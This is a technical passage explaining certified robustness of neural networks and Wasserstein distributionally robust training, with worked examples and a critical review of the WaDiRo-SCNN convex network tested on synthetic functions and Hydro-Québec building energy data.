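Images have too many pixels for a verifier to check every corner of the set of allowed perturbations. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use a classifier with two classes that chooses the "sensitive" one when a convex function g is positive. They certify only sensitive predictions, which convexity makes easy to check. In a spam filter, the sensitive class is spam, because spammers try to make spam look harmless and have no reason to make harmless email look like spam.

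A convex function never runs below its tangent. For an input x in the sensitive class and any other input y, this gives:

g(y) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · (y − x) ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖_* · ‖y − x‖

Here ∇g(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of g at x. The second step bounds a linear function by its dual norm, as for the linear model. The right-hand side stays positive, and the class stays the same, as long as y is closer to x than:

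r(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_*

For g(x) = x² − 1 at x = 3, the output is 8 and the gradient is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The class changes at x = 1, a distance of 2. The certified radius is valid but smaller than the true distance because the tangent reaches zero at about x = 1.67, before the curve does. The certificate is much tighter near the boundary. At x = 1.1, the certified radius is 0.095 and the true distance is 0.1.

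A solver could also find the exact distance here, because the inputs in the other class form a convex set, and finding the nearest point in a convex set is a convex problem. The formula gives a smaller radius but is faster, since it needs only one prediction and one gradient.

The method gives no certificate for the non-sensitive class. At x = 0, g is −1, but the tangent lies below the curve, so it can't be used to prove that g stays negative. Applied to a forecasting model, the same method could prove that predicted consumption stays above 100 kWh near some input, but not that it stays below 500 kWh.

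Requiring the inputs of one class to form a convex set is also restrictive, so Pfrommer and colleagues put a fixed feature map φ, such as φ(x) = (x, |x|), in front of g. The certified radius becomes g(φ(x)) divided by the dual norm of the gradient of g and by the Lipschitz constant of φ. In the example, the engineer can make the region around zero sensitive by using 1 − |x|, which is linear in the new features. At x = 0, the output and the dual norm are both 1. The Lipschitz constant is also 1 when each feature's change is measured separately, so the certified radius is 1, which is exact.

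They tested the method on four tasks with two classes each, and set the thresholds so that both classes had equal accuracy. The comparison here is with ordinary ReLU networks checked by α,β-CROWN:

| Task | Accuracy, feature-convex | Accuracy, ReLU network | Time per input, feature-convex | Time per input, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1.6 ms | 6.1 s |
| Malware | 97.9% | 97.7% | 3.0 ms | 6.1 s |
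| Shirts and T-shirts | 83.1% | 83.9% | 1.8 ms | 6.4 s |
| Cats and dogs | 68.0% | 61.6% | 1.8 ms | 9.1 s |

The certificate was 2,000 to 5,000 times faster, and its formula gives the radius directly, while α,β-CROWN checks one radius at a time. However, the accuracy comparison is biased in favor of the convex networks, because Pfrommer and colleagues kept the ReLU networks small enough to verify. In classifying cats and dogs, a deep network with a built-in Lipschitz limit reached 76.1% accuracy and took 44 ms.

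The certified radii were best when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes, where they matched or beat those of every competing method. On malware, they were about a hundred times larger than those of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input. In a version that covered 24 malware families, the radii for four common families were roughly 5,000 to 12,000. An attacker could therefore rewrite any 5,000 of a file's 262,144 bytes without making it pass as clean. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change more bytes than that.

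For other ways of measuring change, the radii were comparable to those of competing methods but not the best. With a limit on the sum of changes, the formula divides by the largest single slope, which tends to shrink as an image gets more pixels. With a separate limit on each pixel, it divides by the sum of all the slopes, which tends to grow. Both effects would be much smaller for a forecaster with eight inputs.

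Most tasks have more than two classes. Giving each class its own convex score doesn't work, because the classifier compares scores and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest a convex score for the sensitive class and concave scores for the rest, so that the sensitive class's score minus any other is convex. For the malware families, they instead used a feature-convex network to separate malware from clean files and then an ordinary network to name the family, so only the first decision has a certificate.

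How much accuracy a model must lose to be convex is an open question. Without the feature map, their network classified only 73.4% of its own cat and dog training images correctly, although they proved that some convex network fits them all. They take this gap as a sign that training could improve a great deal. The theory is less encouraging for a building forecaster with eight inputs and 2,016 samples, because their general theorem for random data guarantees a perfect fit only when there are at least as many inputs as samples.

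### Rewriting a network as minima and maxima

Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, seem to avoid the loss of accuracy altogether. They prove that every ReLU network, convex or not, equals a function of this form:

g(x) = min over i of max over j of (a_ij · x + b_ij)

Each inner maximum is convex, so a convex solver can find its lowest value, and the smallest of these values is the network's minimum. For example, the earlier network with output weights 1 and −2 equals min(max(0, x), 2 − x). For x between 0 and 3, the minimum of max(0, x) is 0 and the minimum of 2 − x is −1, so the network's minimum is −1. Neither minimization needs yes-or-no variables. Anderson and colleagues combine the separate problems into one convex program, which also returns the worst input.

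This is consistent with the NP-completeness of verification because the hard computation is now in rewriting the network. Their theorem shows that suitable numbers a_ij and b_ij exist, but it doesn't limit how many the network needs. The check takes polynomial time in that number, so unless P = NP, no fast method can turn every ReLU network into a min-max form of manageable size. Even the shallow network with 100 neurons and eight inputs can have up to 2 × 10¹¹ linear pieces.

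Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, presents the rewriting among methods for certifying already trained models, but in the experiments Anderson and colleagues trained min-max functions from the start. The functions were trained to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart and had 15 minima over 15 maxima, or 225 linear functions. One check took 0.48 seconds on average. α,β-CROWN took 3.67 seconds on a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons and similar clean accuracy, and certified smaller pixel changes. But the two models were trained against attacks of different sizes, so the difference in robustness may come partly from training.

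Their other experiment is closer to the forecaster in size. A controller learned from 500 example runs to brake before a junction, using four inputs, the positions and speeds of two vehicles. With ten minima over ten maxima, the method proved that the controller brakes in every state in a box where the other vehicle is approaching or crossing. This guarantee is again one-sided. The same program can't prove a limit on how hard the vehicle brakes, because finding the highest value of a min-max function is not a convex problem.

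## What distributionally robust training guarantees

Besides restricting the model, Pallage and Lesage-Landry try to protect it against problems in the data, such as faulty meter readings or an unusually cold week. They train it for the worst distribution close to the recorded one, with closeness measured by the Wasserstein distance.

### The Wasserstein distance

The training data define a distribution in which each of the N records has probability 1/N. The Wasserstein distance from this distribution to another is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first into the second.

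One large error can produce the same distance as many small ones. For example, four hourly readings might be 100, 200, 300 and 400 kWh. If a fault changes the last reading to 480 kWh, a quarter of the probability moves by 80 kWh, so the distance is 20 kWh. If a badly calibrated meter instead adds 20 kWh to every reading, the distance is also 20 kWh.

In forecasting, each record z = (x, y) holds the inputs and the label, meaning the recorded consumption, and both can move. The engineer picks a radius ρ and solves:

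minimise over the weights: the largest expected loss over all distributions Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ

P is the training data and W is the Wasserstein distance. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) explain why they prefer this distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative that compares probabilities at the same points. Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set around the training data must give each recorded value a positive probability. A continuous quantity such as temperature has zero probability of taking any exact value, so the set can't contain the true distribution, while a large enough Wasserstein set can.

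### From a worst case to a penalty on the weights

The inner problem searches over infinitely many distributions, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that it often reduces to a convex program of manageable size. Their proof replaces the limit on total movement with a price λ per unit of distance:

worst expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of: λρ + (1/N) · Σ max over z of (loss(z) − λ · ‖z − z_j‖)

With a penalty for moving records, there is a separate problem for each record z_j, which is to find the point z that maximizes the loss at z minus the penalty for moving z_j to z.

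This problem has a simple answer for a linear model with absolute loss. The loss |w · x − y| is the absolute value of the product of two vectors, (w, −1) and (x, y). Moving a record by a distance of 1 can therefore raise the loss by at most the dual norm ‖(w, −1)‖_*. If λ is smaller than this number, moving a record ever further in the right direction gains more than it costs, and the maximum is infinite. If λ is at least this large, moving never pays, and every record stays where it is. The lowest total comes from setting λ equal to the dual norm:

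worst expected loss = average loss + ρ · ‖(w, −1)‖_*

The penalty depends on how the engineer measures a change in a record. For the weights (3, −2, 0.5) used earlier, it takes these values:

| Size of a change | Dual norm of (w, −1) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | the larger of 1 and the largest absolute weight | 3ρ |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | square root of 1 plus the sum of squared weights | 3.77ρ |
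| Largest absolute change (ℓ∞) | 1 plus the sum of absolute weights | 6.5ρ |

For other convex losses, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn replace the norm with the maximum slope of the loss. The formula is exact if records can take any value. If temperature can only lie between −35 and 40 °C, the formula gives an upper bound, because it also allows records outside that range.

This kind of robust training is hardly more difficult than ordinary training. With the ℓ1 distance, it is a linear program with about 2,025 variables for eight inputs and 2,016 hours.

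Penalties on the size of the weights are much older than this theory. Engineers call them regularisation and use them to stop a model from fitting noise. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, showed how the two are related. Suppose the cost of moving a record is the size of the change in its inputs plus c times the change in its label. The penalty is then:

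ρ · max(‖w‖_*, 1/c)

As c grows, 1/c goes to zero and only the ordinary penalty ρ · ‖w‖_* remains. Ordinary regularisation therefore corresponds to assuming that the labels are certain, which a utility worried about faulty meters has reason to doubt.

### When robust training changes nothing

Allowing for wrong labels has a side effect. With the ℓ1 distance, the penalty is:

ρ · max(1, largest absolute weight)

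The 1 comes from the fixed weight of −1 on the label. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2017) derives a linear program for this case, where the 1 appears in the constraint that the penalty variable must be at least 1. The penalty is ρ whenever all weights lie between −1 and 1. If ordinary training gives such weights, robust training can return the same model for every ρ.

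Whether this happens depends on the units. If each extra degree adds 5 kWh, the weight on temperature is 5 when the label is in kilowatt-hours but 0.005 in megawatt-hours. At 0.005, the weight would not affect the penalty. Rescaling all the data to a standard deviation of 1 removes the dependence on units but tends to make weights small. With a single input and squared loss, the weight on rescaled data equals the correlation between input and label, which never exceeds 1. Chen and Paschalidis suggest a weighted distance for data whose columns differ greatly in scale, which lets the engineer choose what size of temperature error counts as much as a 1 kWh error.

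With the Euclidean distance, the penalty is also weak for small weights, although it has no completely flat region. Raising a single weight from 0 to 0.5 increases the penalty by only 0.12ρ, compared with 0.5ρ under ordinary regularisation.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that robust and ordinary training also have the same solutions whenever the steepness of the loss doesn't depend on the decision, as when choosing how much stock to order before demand is known. They suggest this may explain why ordinary solutions do surprisingly well on such problems.

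Hu and colleagues found in 2018 that some forms of distributionally robust classification also reduce to ordinary training. For example, suppose the permitted distributions only reweight the recorded examples, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst distribution puts as much weight as permitted on the wrong answers, so the worst expected loss depends only on the share of wrong answers and never falls as that share rises. The classifier with the fewest errors is therefore optimal for both kinds of training.

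### An average is not a proof for every input

The sum of average loss and penalty is a certificate that bounds the expected loss under every distribution within ρ of the training data. An engineer can calculate this bound for any linear model, however the model was trained, and robust training finds the model with the lowest bound. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also give two linear programs that compute a confidence interval for the expected absolute error of a fixed model.

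But the certificate limits only an average, so a specification that limits the forecast in every hour needs a different kind of proof.

The certificate allows errors of any size on single inputs if they are rare enough, as the worst-case distributions show. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct these distributions by splitting a share γ off one record and moving it by a distance proportional to ρN/γ. With 2,016 records and ρ = 0.01, moving a whole record by about 20 units shifts the distribution as far as moving a hundredth of it by 2,016 units. Both moves can add the same amount to the expected loss.

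Robust training can still help a model pass verification, because its penalty contains almost the same norm as a linear model's worst-case output change, L_δ = δ · ‖w‖_*. For the earlier weights (3, −2, 0.5), with δ = 0.1 and the ℓ1 distance, the worst-case change is 0.3. If the tolerance is 0.2, no weight may exceed 2 in absolute value, and a high enough ρ will bring the weights below that limit.

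A tolerance of 0.05 requires weights of at most 0.5, but the penalty is flat below 1, so raising ρ can't force the weights down that far. The engineer could instead add the constraint ‖w‖_* ≤ τ/δ to the training problem, where τ is the tolerance. This constraint is convex and guarantees that the model passes, without any need to consider other distributions.

Small weights therefore support the claim that verification is more likely to succeed, but mainly for stability specifications. They don't prevent negative forecasts. The connection is also weaker for the gated form of the shallow convex network, because its penalty is computed with the gates' on-off states fixed, while a real change in temperature can switch a gate.

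A stricter version of the Wasserstein distance comes closer to local robustness. It measures the largest distance that any probability mass moves, instead of the average distance. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the worst case under this version essentially moves each training record separately to the worst point within ρ of it. The result is still an average over the training records, and it does not cover inputs far from all of them.

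### Certificates for deep networks

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst point for each record is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They make the problem easier by fixing a penalty γ on squared distance instead of fixing the radius, and by using smooth activation functions such as the ELU, which resembles the ReLU but has no kink.

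A one-number example shows why the penalty weight γ must be large. Let the loss be z² and take a single record at z = 1. With γ = 3, the loss minus the penalty for moving the record is z² − 3(z − 1)², which has a single peak of 1.5 at z = 1.5. Gradient ascent finds this peak easily. With γ below 1 there is no peak, because the loss grows faster than the penalty. In general, γ must be large compared with how quickly the slope of the loss changes, but a larger γ gives protection against smaller shifts.

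For any radius ρ, measured here in squared distance, their certificate for the worst expected loss is:

γρ + average of the priced losses + an error term for limited data

In the example, the record moved by 0.5, so the radius reached is 0.5² = 0.25. Without the error term, the certificate is 3 · 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.25, which equals the worst expected loss at that radius. At ρ = 1, the certificate is 4.5, while the true value is 4. The certificate holds at every radius but is tightest at the radius reached with the penalty of 3.

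The main weakness is the error term, which grows roughly with √(d/N) for a network with d weights and N training examples. With 10,000 weights and 2,016 training hours, √(d/N) is about 2.2 before the theorem's other factors. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omitted the error term when they plotted the certificate in their experiments. They also suggest applying the formula to the test examples, which avoids the error term but covers only shifts around that particular test set.

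On handwritten digits, the method and the alternatives tested all reached at least 99% accuracy. The penalized loss had the required single peak for 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The method matched or beat other defences against small attacks but did worse against large ones. It also produced smaller slopes near the test images, which should help with local robustness. But it replaces the ReLU, which complicates exact verification because the mixed-integer encoding relies on the ReLU having two straight pieces.

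Chu's certificate doesn't require a smooth loss or a Lipschitz constant. It starts from the largest increase in loss that moving any training record by at most t can cause. It then adds the average training loss to the height, at ρ, of the lowest concave curve above this function of t. The sum is an upper bound on the average loss under any distribution within distance ρ of the training data, measured by the usual Wasserstein distance.

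For example, suppose the loss for a single record jumps by 5 once the record has moved 0.02, as might happen at a threshold in a decision tree. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 5 over that distance and then stays flat. At ρ = 0.01 its height is 2.5, which is exactly the largest possible increase in expected loss, because the worst distribution moves half of the record's probability by 0.02. A Lipschitz constant gives no bound here because the loss jumps. An estimate based on the slope at the record would be zero, but such estimates are only approximations for very small shifts.

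But finding the largest rise within a distance t requires a search like a verifier's. For deep networks, Chu therefore uses a looser bound that combines simple rules for each layer. Chu reports that this bound was still tighter than Lipschitz and slope-based estimates in a regression experiment.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) presents a method for checking rare, severe outcomes that an average can hide. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level 5% is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The method bounds CVaR for every input distribution with a given mean and covariance, using a semidefinite program with no binary variables. For a network with eight inputs and 70 hidden neurons, the program's main matrix has only 79 rows. The check is sufficient but not exact, so an acceptable network may fail it.

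Whether a limit on CVaR holds can depend on the chosen level, ε. Suppose a linear forecaster's output has a mean of 300 kWh and a standard deviation of 30 kWh. Over all distributions with these values, the largest possible CVaR is 300 + 30 · √((1 − ε)/ε). This gives 431 kWh at 5% and 598 kWh at 1%, so a limit of 500 kWh holds at 5% but fails at 1%. If the outputs were normally distributed, the CVaR at 5% would be only about 362 kWh.

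Kishida recommends comparing the result with the CVaR on held-out data. Even at a strict level, the guarantee is about an average of bad cases, and it no longer holds if an ice storm changes the mean or covariance of the inputs.

### Does it tolerate corrupted data?

Pallage and Lesage-Landry expect robust training to resist outliers and noise, and so to need less data cleaning. The main argument for this comes from Chen and Paschalidis, who assume that a minority of records comes from a separate, corrupted distribution. They argue that, with a suitable radius, the set of distributions contains the true one and excludes the corrupted one.

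In the toy example, the true values are spread evenly over ten points from 0.1 to 1, and the corrupted values are 1 or 2 with equal probability. The distance between these two distributions is 0.95. If 20% of a large dataset is corrupted, the data lie 0.19 from the true distribution and 0.76 from the corrupted one, so a ball around the data with any radius between these two numbers contains the true distribution and excludes the corrupted one.

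Including the true distribution in the set makes the certificate valid for clean data, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen model is the best one for that data. A set that extends 0.19 from the data in every direction includes the clean distribution, but it also includes one in which 40% of the values are corrupted, and the model must be trained to handle both.

Zhai and colleagues (2021) and Nietert and colleagues (2023) object that distributionally robust training can even magnify outliers. The effect is easiest to see when the permitted distributions reweight records instead of moving them. Suppose four meter readings are 100 kWh and a fault makes the fifth 1,000 kWh, and the model predicts a single constant. The best constant depends on the training method:

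| Training method | Best constant |
|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 100 kWh |
| Average squared error | 280 kWh |
| Worst absolute error when all the weight may go to any one record | 550 kWh |

The robust method does worst because the faulty reading has the largest error and therefore receives the most weight.

The Wasserstein formula for linear models doesn't have this problem, because its penalty doesn't depend on the records. Outliers affect the average loss exactly as they do in ordinary training. In the table, the protection against the faulty reading comes from using absolute instead of squared error, and Wasserstein training with absolute error would also predict 100 kWh.

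Absolute error doesn't protect against large errors in the inputs, as Chen and Paschalidis point out, and there the penalty helps only sometimes. Take 50 correct records with x = 1 and y = 1, so that the right weight is 1, and add one corrupted record:

| Corrupted record | Weight from ordinary training | Weight from robust training (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 100, y = 300 | 3 | 1 if ρ is above 0.98 |
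| x = 100, y = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 for every ρ |

The penalty corrects for an outlier that makes the model too steep but not for one that makes it too flat, which a single faulty temperature reading could do. Chen and Paschalidis report that their method predicted better than a range of other regression methods on synthetic datasets, so it may often help in practice, but the theory doesn't support skipping data cleaning.

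Zhai et al. and Nietert et al. respond to the objection with methods that ignore a small share of the data when taking the worst case. In the meter example, leaving out one record in five would restore the right answer of 100 kWh. But a genuine hour of extreme demand can look just like a fault, and a method that drops it would leave out the conditions in which the grid operator most needs a good forecast.

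### Choosing the radius

If ρ is large enough, the set contains the true distribution with high probability, and the certificate then limits the expected error on new data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a formula for such a radius, assuming that extreme values are rare enough. With eight inputs and a label, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/9), so halving it would take 512 times as much data, or about 118 years of records instead of twelve weeks.

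Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues advise against using the radius from this formula because it makes solutions too cautious. The formula's constants are larger than necessary, and the certificate can hold even if the true distribution lies outside the set. They cite a result that a radius shrinking like N^(−1/2) is best for large samples, although the set is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably. At that rate, quadrupling the sample size N halves the radius.

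If the radius is too large, the data have little effect on the model. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio example, the best portfolio approaches an equal split between all assets as the radius grows, whatever their past returns. The weights of a linear forecaster with the Euclidean penalty would approach zero.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which test candidate values on held-out or resampled data. The radius ρ then becomes a hyperparameter, replacing the penalty strength that an engineer would tune in ordinary regularised training. A radius chosen this way no longer comes with the stated probability that the set contains the true distribution. If the validation weeks are normal, the chosen radius will tend to suit normal weeks.

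The radius ρ matters most when conditions change. Unlike Pallage and Lesage-Landry's bound on the expected error, the certificate still applies if the new distribution lies within ρ of the training data. A utility could estimate a suitable ρ by measuring how far the data from past weeks, including weeks with storms, lay from the data for the twelve weeks before each. These estimates would tend to be too high, because a week's 168 hourly records, with nine values each, can lie some distance from the training data even when conditions have not changed.

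## A convex and distributionally robust network tested on energy data

Pallage and Lesage-Landry combine convex training with the Wasserstein penalty in one model, the WaDiRo-SCNN. The simple penalty formula works for linear models, but a network with a hidden layer is not linear in its inputs, so they rewrite the network as a linear regression on a longer list of inputs.

### The network as a linear regression

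The gated form of the network adds up linear functions v_i − w_i, and each gate s_i switches one of them on or off. The engineer draws the gates before training, so a program can compute each gate's state for every recorded hour in advance.

Take two inputs, x = (2, 5), and three gates, of which the first and third are on. Write down x for each gate that is on and zeros for each gate that is off:

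(2, 5, 0, 0, 2, 5)

The network's prediction is the sum of the numbers in this list, each multiplied by the matching entry of v_1 − w_1, v_2 − w_2 or v_3 − w_3. Because v and w have their own sign constraints, the training program keeps them separate and uses the list twice. With eight inputs and 70 gates, every hour becomes a record z of 1,120 numbers plus the label.

The absolute error for that hour is |β · z|, where β holds all the v's, all the −w's and a fixed weight of −1 on the label. A linear model's error has the same form, so the penalty carries over:

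ℓ1 distance: average error + ρ · max(1, largest absolute entry in any v_i or w_i)
Euclidean distance: average error + ρ · √(1 + Σ (‖v_i‖² + ‖w_i‖²))

The first version is a linear program with about 3,100 variables and 282,000 sign constraints for 70 gates and 2,016 hours. Pallage timed training on a desktop computer with an open-source solver, using a test function with four inputs. Training a network of 50 neurons on 2,000 samples took 22 seconds, and training one of 500 neurons on 2,500 samples took 23 minutes. At half a minute per model, the same computer could train the utility's 52,000 models in 18 days, although a building has twice as many inputs as the test function.

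The new penalty is also likely to remove fewer neurons than the original, which would leave more gates for the verifier to handle. The original convex program penalizes the length of each vector separately, which pushes many vectors to exactly zero and removes their neurons. The ℓ1 version above penalizes only the single largest entry, and the Euclidean version penalizes all the vectors together.

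### What the radius covers

The rewriting changes the meaning of ρ, because it now limits the distance between expanded records. Suppose 40 gates are on and the temperature reading is wrong by 0.1 in rescaled units. The temperature appears 80 times in the expanded record, so the ℓ1 distance is 8. An error of 0.1 in the meter reading gives a distance of 0.1. A radius of 0.01 therefore covers an average meter error of 0.01 but an average temperature error of 0.000125. Using the Euclidean distance reduces this imbalance from a factor of 80 to about 9. If the temperature error also switches a gate, even a small error changes a whole block of the record from x to zeros.

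Some permitted distributions also contain records that no weather could produce, such as one where the first gate's copy of the temperature is −10 °C and the third gate's is 5 °C. Pallage and Lesage-Landry call their reformulation exact, which is true for expanded records, but for real buildings it gives an upper bound on the worst expected error.

The method can still produce an accurate model, because ρ is tuned. But a utility that wants to set ρ from past storms would have to measure distances between expanded records, and remeasure them whenever it draws new gates.

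### The error bound

With twelve weeks of data and 95% confidence, their bound on the expected error is the average training error plus a margin of about 0.17 · B · R. After the rewriting, β contains the fixed weight of −1, so B is at least 1. R is at least the highest recorded consumption, because the label is part of the record. Without rescaling, the margin is therefore at least 83 kWh for a building that peaks at 500 kWh.

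More neurons can loosen the bound further. With 70 gates, an expanded record can be up to 140 times as large as the original inputs in the ℓ1 norm, or about 12 times in the Euclidean norm.

A second formula covers the error in a single new hour:

chance that the error reaches t ≤ (average training error + margin) / t

If the average training error is 10 kWh and the margin is 83 kWh, the chance of an error of 200 kWh or more is at most 47%. That bound is too loose for grid planning. Pallage also concedes that time-series forecasting doesn't always satisfy the assumption of independent samples from one distribution.

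### Hard limits on the forecast

Convex training lets the engineer add limits on the predictions ŷ_j to the training program, as long as the limits are convex:

l_j ≤ ŷ_j ≤ u_j (a range)
|ŷ_j − ŷ_(j−1)| ≤ r_j (a maximum change from one hour to the next)

A third kind limits a running total of inputs and predictions, which can describe how a battery charges or a building warms up.

Physics-informed neural networks, the usual way to build such knowledge into a model, add a penalty to the training loss when the model violates a limit. The engineer has to tune the weight of each penalty, and the trained network may still violate a limit if that improves the fit. A convex solver either satisfies the limits exactly or reports that no network with those gates can. Pallage and Lesage-Landry also prove that a wide enough network trained this way is as good as the best ordinary ReLU network under the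 same limits.

The limits apply only at the training samples. An engineer could also require a non-negative forecast at invented inputs, such as −35 °C on a windy Sunday, because a limit on the forecast doesn't need a recorded label. The problem would stay convex, but the limits still wouldn't apply between the chosen points.

### Computing the worst-case output change

The verification program searches for the input x and the change e that move the prediction most. For each gate it has a variable γ_i, which must be 0 or 1:

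s_i · x ≤ M · γ_i
s_i · x ≥ −M · (1 − γ_i)

M is a large constant. The first line forces γ_i to be 1 when s_i · x is positive, and the second forces it to be 0 when s_i · x is negative. For each input, four more constraints copy x into the expanded record if γ_i = 1 and fill in zeros if γ_i = 0. The changed input x + e needs its own set of these variables and constraints. Because the program maximises the absolute difference between the two predictions, one last yes-or-no variable records which is higher.

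A network with P gates therefore needs 2P + 1 yes-or-no variables. Converting it to ReLU form first could double that number, since each gate can turn into two neurons, one from v_i and one from w_i.

The gated form also has a drawback that the ReLU form avoids. On the boundary of a gate, where s_i · x = 0, the constraints allow γ_i to be either 0 or 1, so the program can compare an input with itself, with the gate on in one copy and off in the other. L_δ is therefore at least as large as the network's largest jump at a gate, even when δ is almost zero.

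Pallage and Lesage-Landry report training times but no verification times. The largest network they verified had 24 neurons, which means 49 yes-or-no variables if each neuron has its own gate. Their building models could have up to 70 neurons (141 variables), and the networks in their synthetic tests up to 300 (601 variables). Small programs with such variables are often quick to solve, but the study contains no evidence on how solving time grows with network size.

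### Four synthetic functions with outliers

The first experiment tests whether the network can learn a curved function from badly corrupted data. Pallage and Lesage-Landry took four functions commonly used to test optimisation software: McCormick and Picheny-Goldstein-Price, with two inputs each, and Keane and Ackley, with four. They sampled 2,000 points from each function and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

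They then added noise and outliers to the training and validation data but kept the test data clean. They used the sliced Wasserstein distance to check that each outlier really was one. This method projects two datasets onto many random lines, computes the Wasserstein distance along each line, which is easy in one dimension, and averages the results. They accepted a candidate outlier only if adding it shifted the dataset by more than a set threshold, compared with adding a genuine point.

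In experiment A, 40% of the training data were outliers and the validation data had none. Experiments B and C spread outliers over both sets, at 10% in B and 40% in C. The distributionally robust network was compared with convex networks that had an ordinary penalty or no penalty, two linear models and a four-layer deep network.

Pallage gives the absolute test errors. These are the mean absolute errors in experiment C, the hardest:

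| Model | McCormick | Picheny-Goldstein-Price | Keane | Ackley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaDiRo-SCNN | 6.18 | 1.12 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Convex network, ordinary penalty | 2.16 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Convex network, no penalty | 2.01 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 39.03 | 3.13 | 0.03 | 1.83 |
| Robust linear model | 9.43 | 2.88 | 0.03 | 20.31 |
| Linear model, ordinary penalty | 7.48 | 1.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

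With 40% outliers, the convex network with no protection beat the robust one on three of the four functions. Across all three experiments, the robust network had a lower error than the convex network with an ordinary penalty in 2 of 12 cases, a higher error in 6 and the same error to two decimals in 4. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that the distributionally robust penalty improves accuracy over a lasso or ridge penalty, which engineers have used for decades. However, the robust network did far better than the other two convex networks on Keane in experiment C.

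Pallage and Lesage-Landry describe the robust network as conservative and say its errors are low but not always the lowest. This description fits experiments A and B better than C.

The robust linear model shows that convex, distributionally robust training doesn't guarantee accuracy. On Ackley, whose values lie between 0 and about 22, its average error was 20, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary linear model. It has only two hyperparameters to tune, but the validation data in experiment C were full of outliers, so a misleading tuning score may have led to a bad choice of radius.

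The comparison with the deep network is weaker evidence for convex training than the error counts suggest. The deep network had a higher error than the WaDiRo-SCNN in 8 of 12 cases and a lower one in 2, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that it "often excels". But it had only 100 tuning trials, against 400 for every other model, because it took so long to train. Its search range also included learning rates up to 2.7, at which training a deep network will usually fail. Its average error of 39 on McCormick, whose values run from about −2 to 65, suggests a failed run more than a limit of deep networks. The experiment supports the narrower point that a deep network is easy to train badly with few tuning trials and corrupted data.

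### Sixteen buildings in Montréal

The second experiment used about two and a half years of hourly data from 16 non-residential buildings connected to three neighbouring substations. Each week, Pallage and Lesage-Landry trained the models on the previous twelve weeks of data. They compared the WaDiRo-SCNN with a robust linear model, a linear support vector regression and a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between new and recorded hours and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Each model had 15 tuning trials.

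The text lists two hyperparameters for the WaDiRo-SCNN, the radius and the maximum number of neurons. The tables list a third, the choice between the ℓ1 and Euclidean distances. Even with three, the WaDiRo-SCNN had one fewer than the Gaussian process.

The WaDiRo-SCNN had a lower mean absolute error than the Gaussian process on 10 of the 16 buildings, and the two had similar root mean squared errors. If the models were equally good and the buildings independent, the WaDiRo-SCNN would still have the lower error on at least 10 buildings 23% of the time, so Pallage and Lesage-Landry are right to call the two "on par". Both usually did better than the linear models, so the nonlinear fit was useful.

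They also trained a version whose forecasts had to be non-negative at every training sample. It was about as accurate as the version without the constraint, and it produced the fewest impossible forecasts in the test:

| Model | Negative forecasts |
|---|---|
| WaDiRo-SCNN with the constraint | 1,431 |
| WaDiRo-SCNN | 2,277 |
| Gaussian process | 2,404 |
| Robust linear model | 3,495 |
| Support vector regression | 4,625 |

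The constraint removed 37% of the violations. The study is inconsistent about the test period, as the main text describes year-round forecasts but an appendix mentions testing "for the winter season only". If the test covered a full year, about 1% of the forecasts were still negative. If it covered only winter, the share would be several times higher. A winter test would also leave out most changes of season, when robust training ought to matter most.

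A simpler way to enforce this limit is to replace every negative forecast with zero. This removes all violations on all inputs and can't increase the error, because real consumption is never negative. Constraints in training are more useful for limits that apply to many hours jointly, where correcting one forecast at a time doesn't work.

The building test did not include a deep network. Pallage and Lesage-Landry argue that deep learning has little industrial acceptance for this task because it makes the pipeline too heavy. That may be true, but the test therefore doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the simpler model loses on the one dataset from the intended application. They also say they applied all the models naively and that more sophisticated methods might do better. Pallage shows forecasts that follow one building well and another poorly.

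Outsiders can check only part of this work. A Python version of the method is public on PyPI as *WaDiRo-SCNN*, but the building data belong to Hydro-Québec. Pallage and Lesage-Landry disclose in the journal version that Hilo, the Hydro-Québec business that runs Québec's virtual power plant, helped fund the work.

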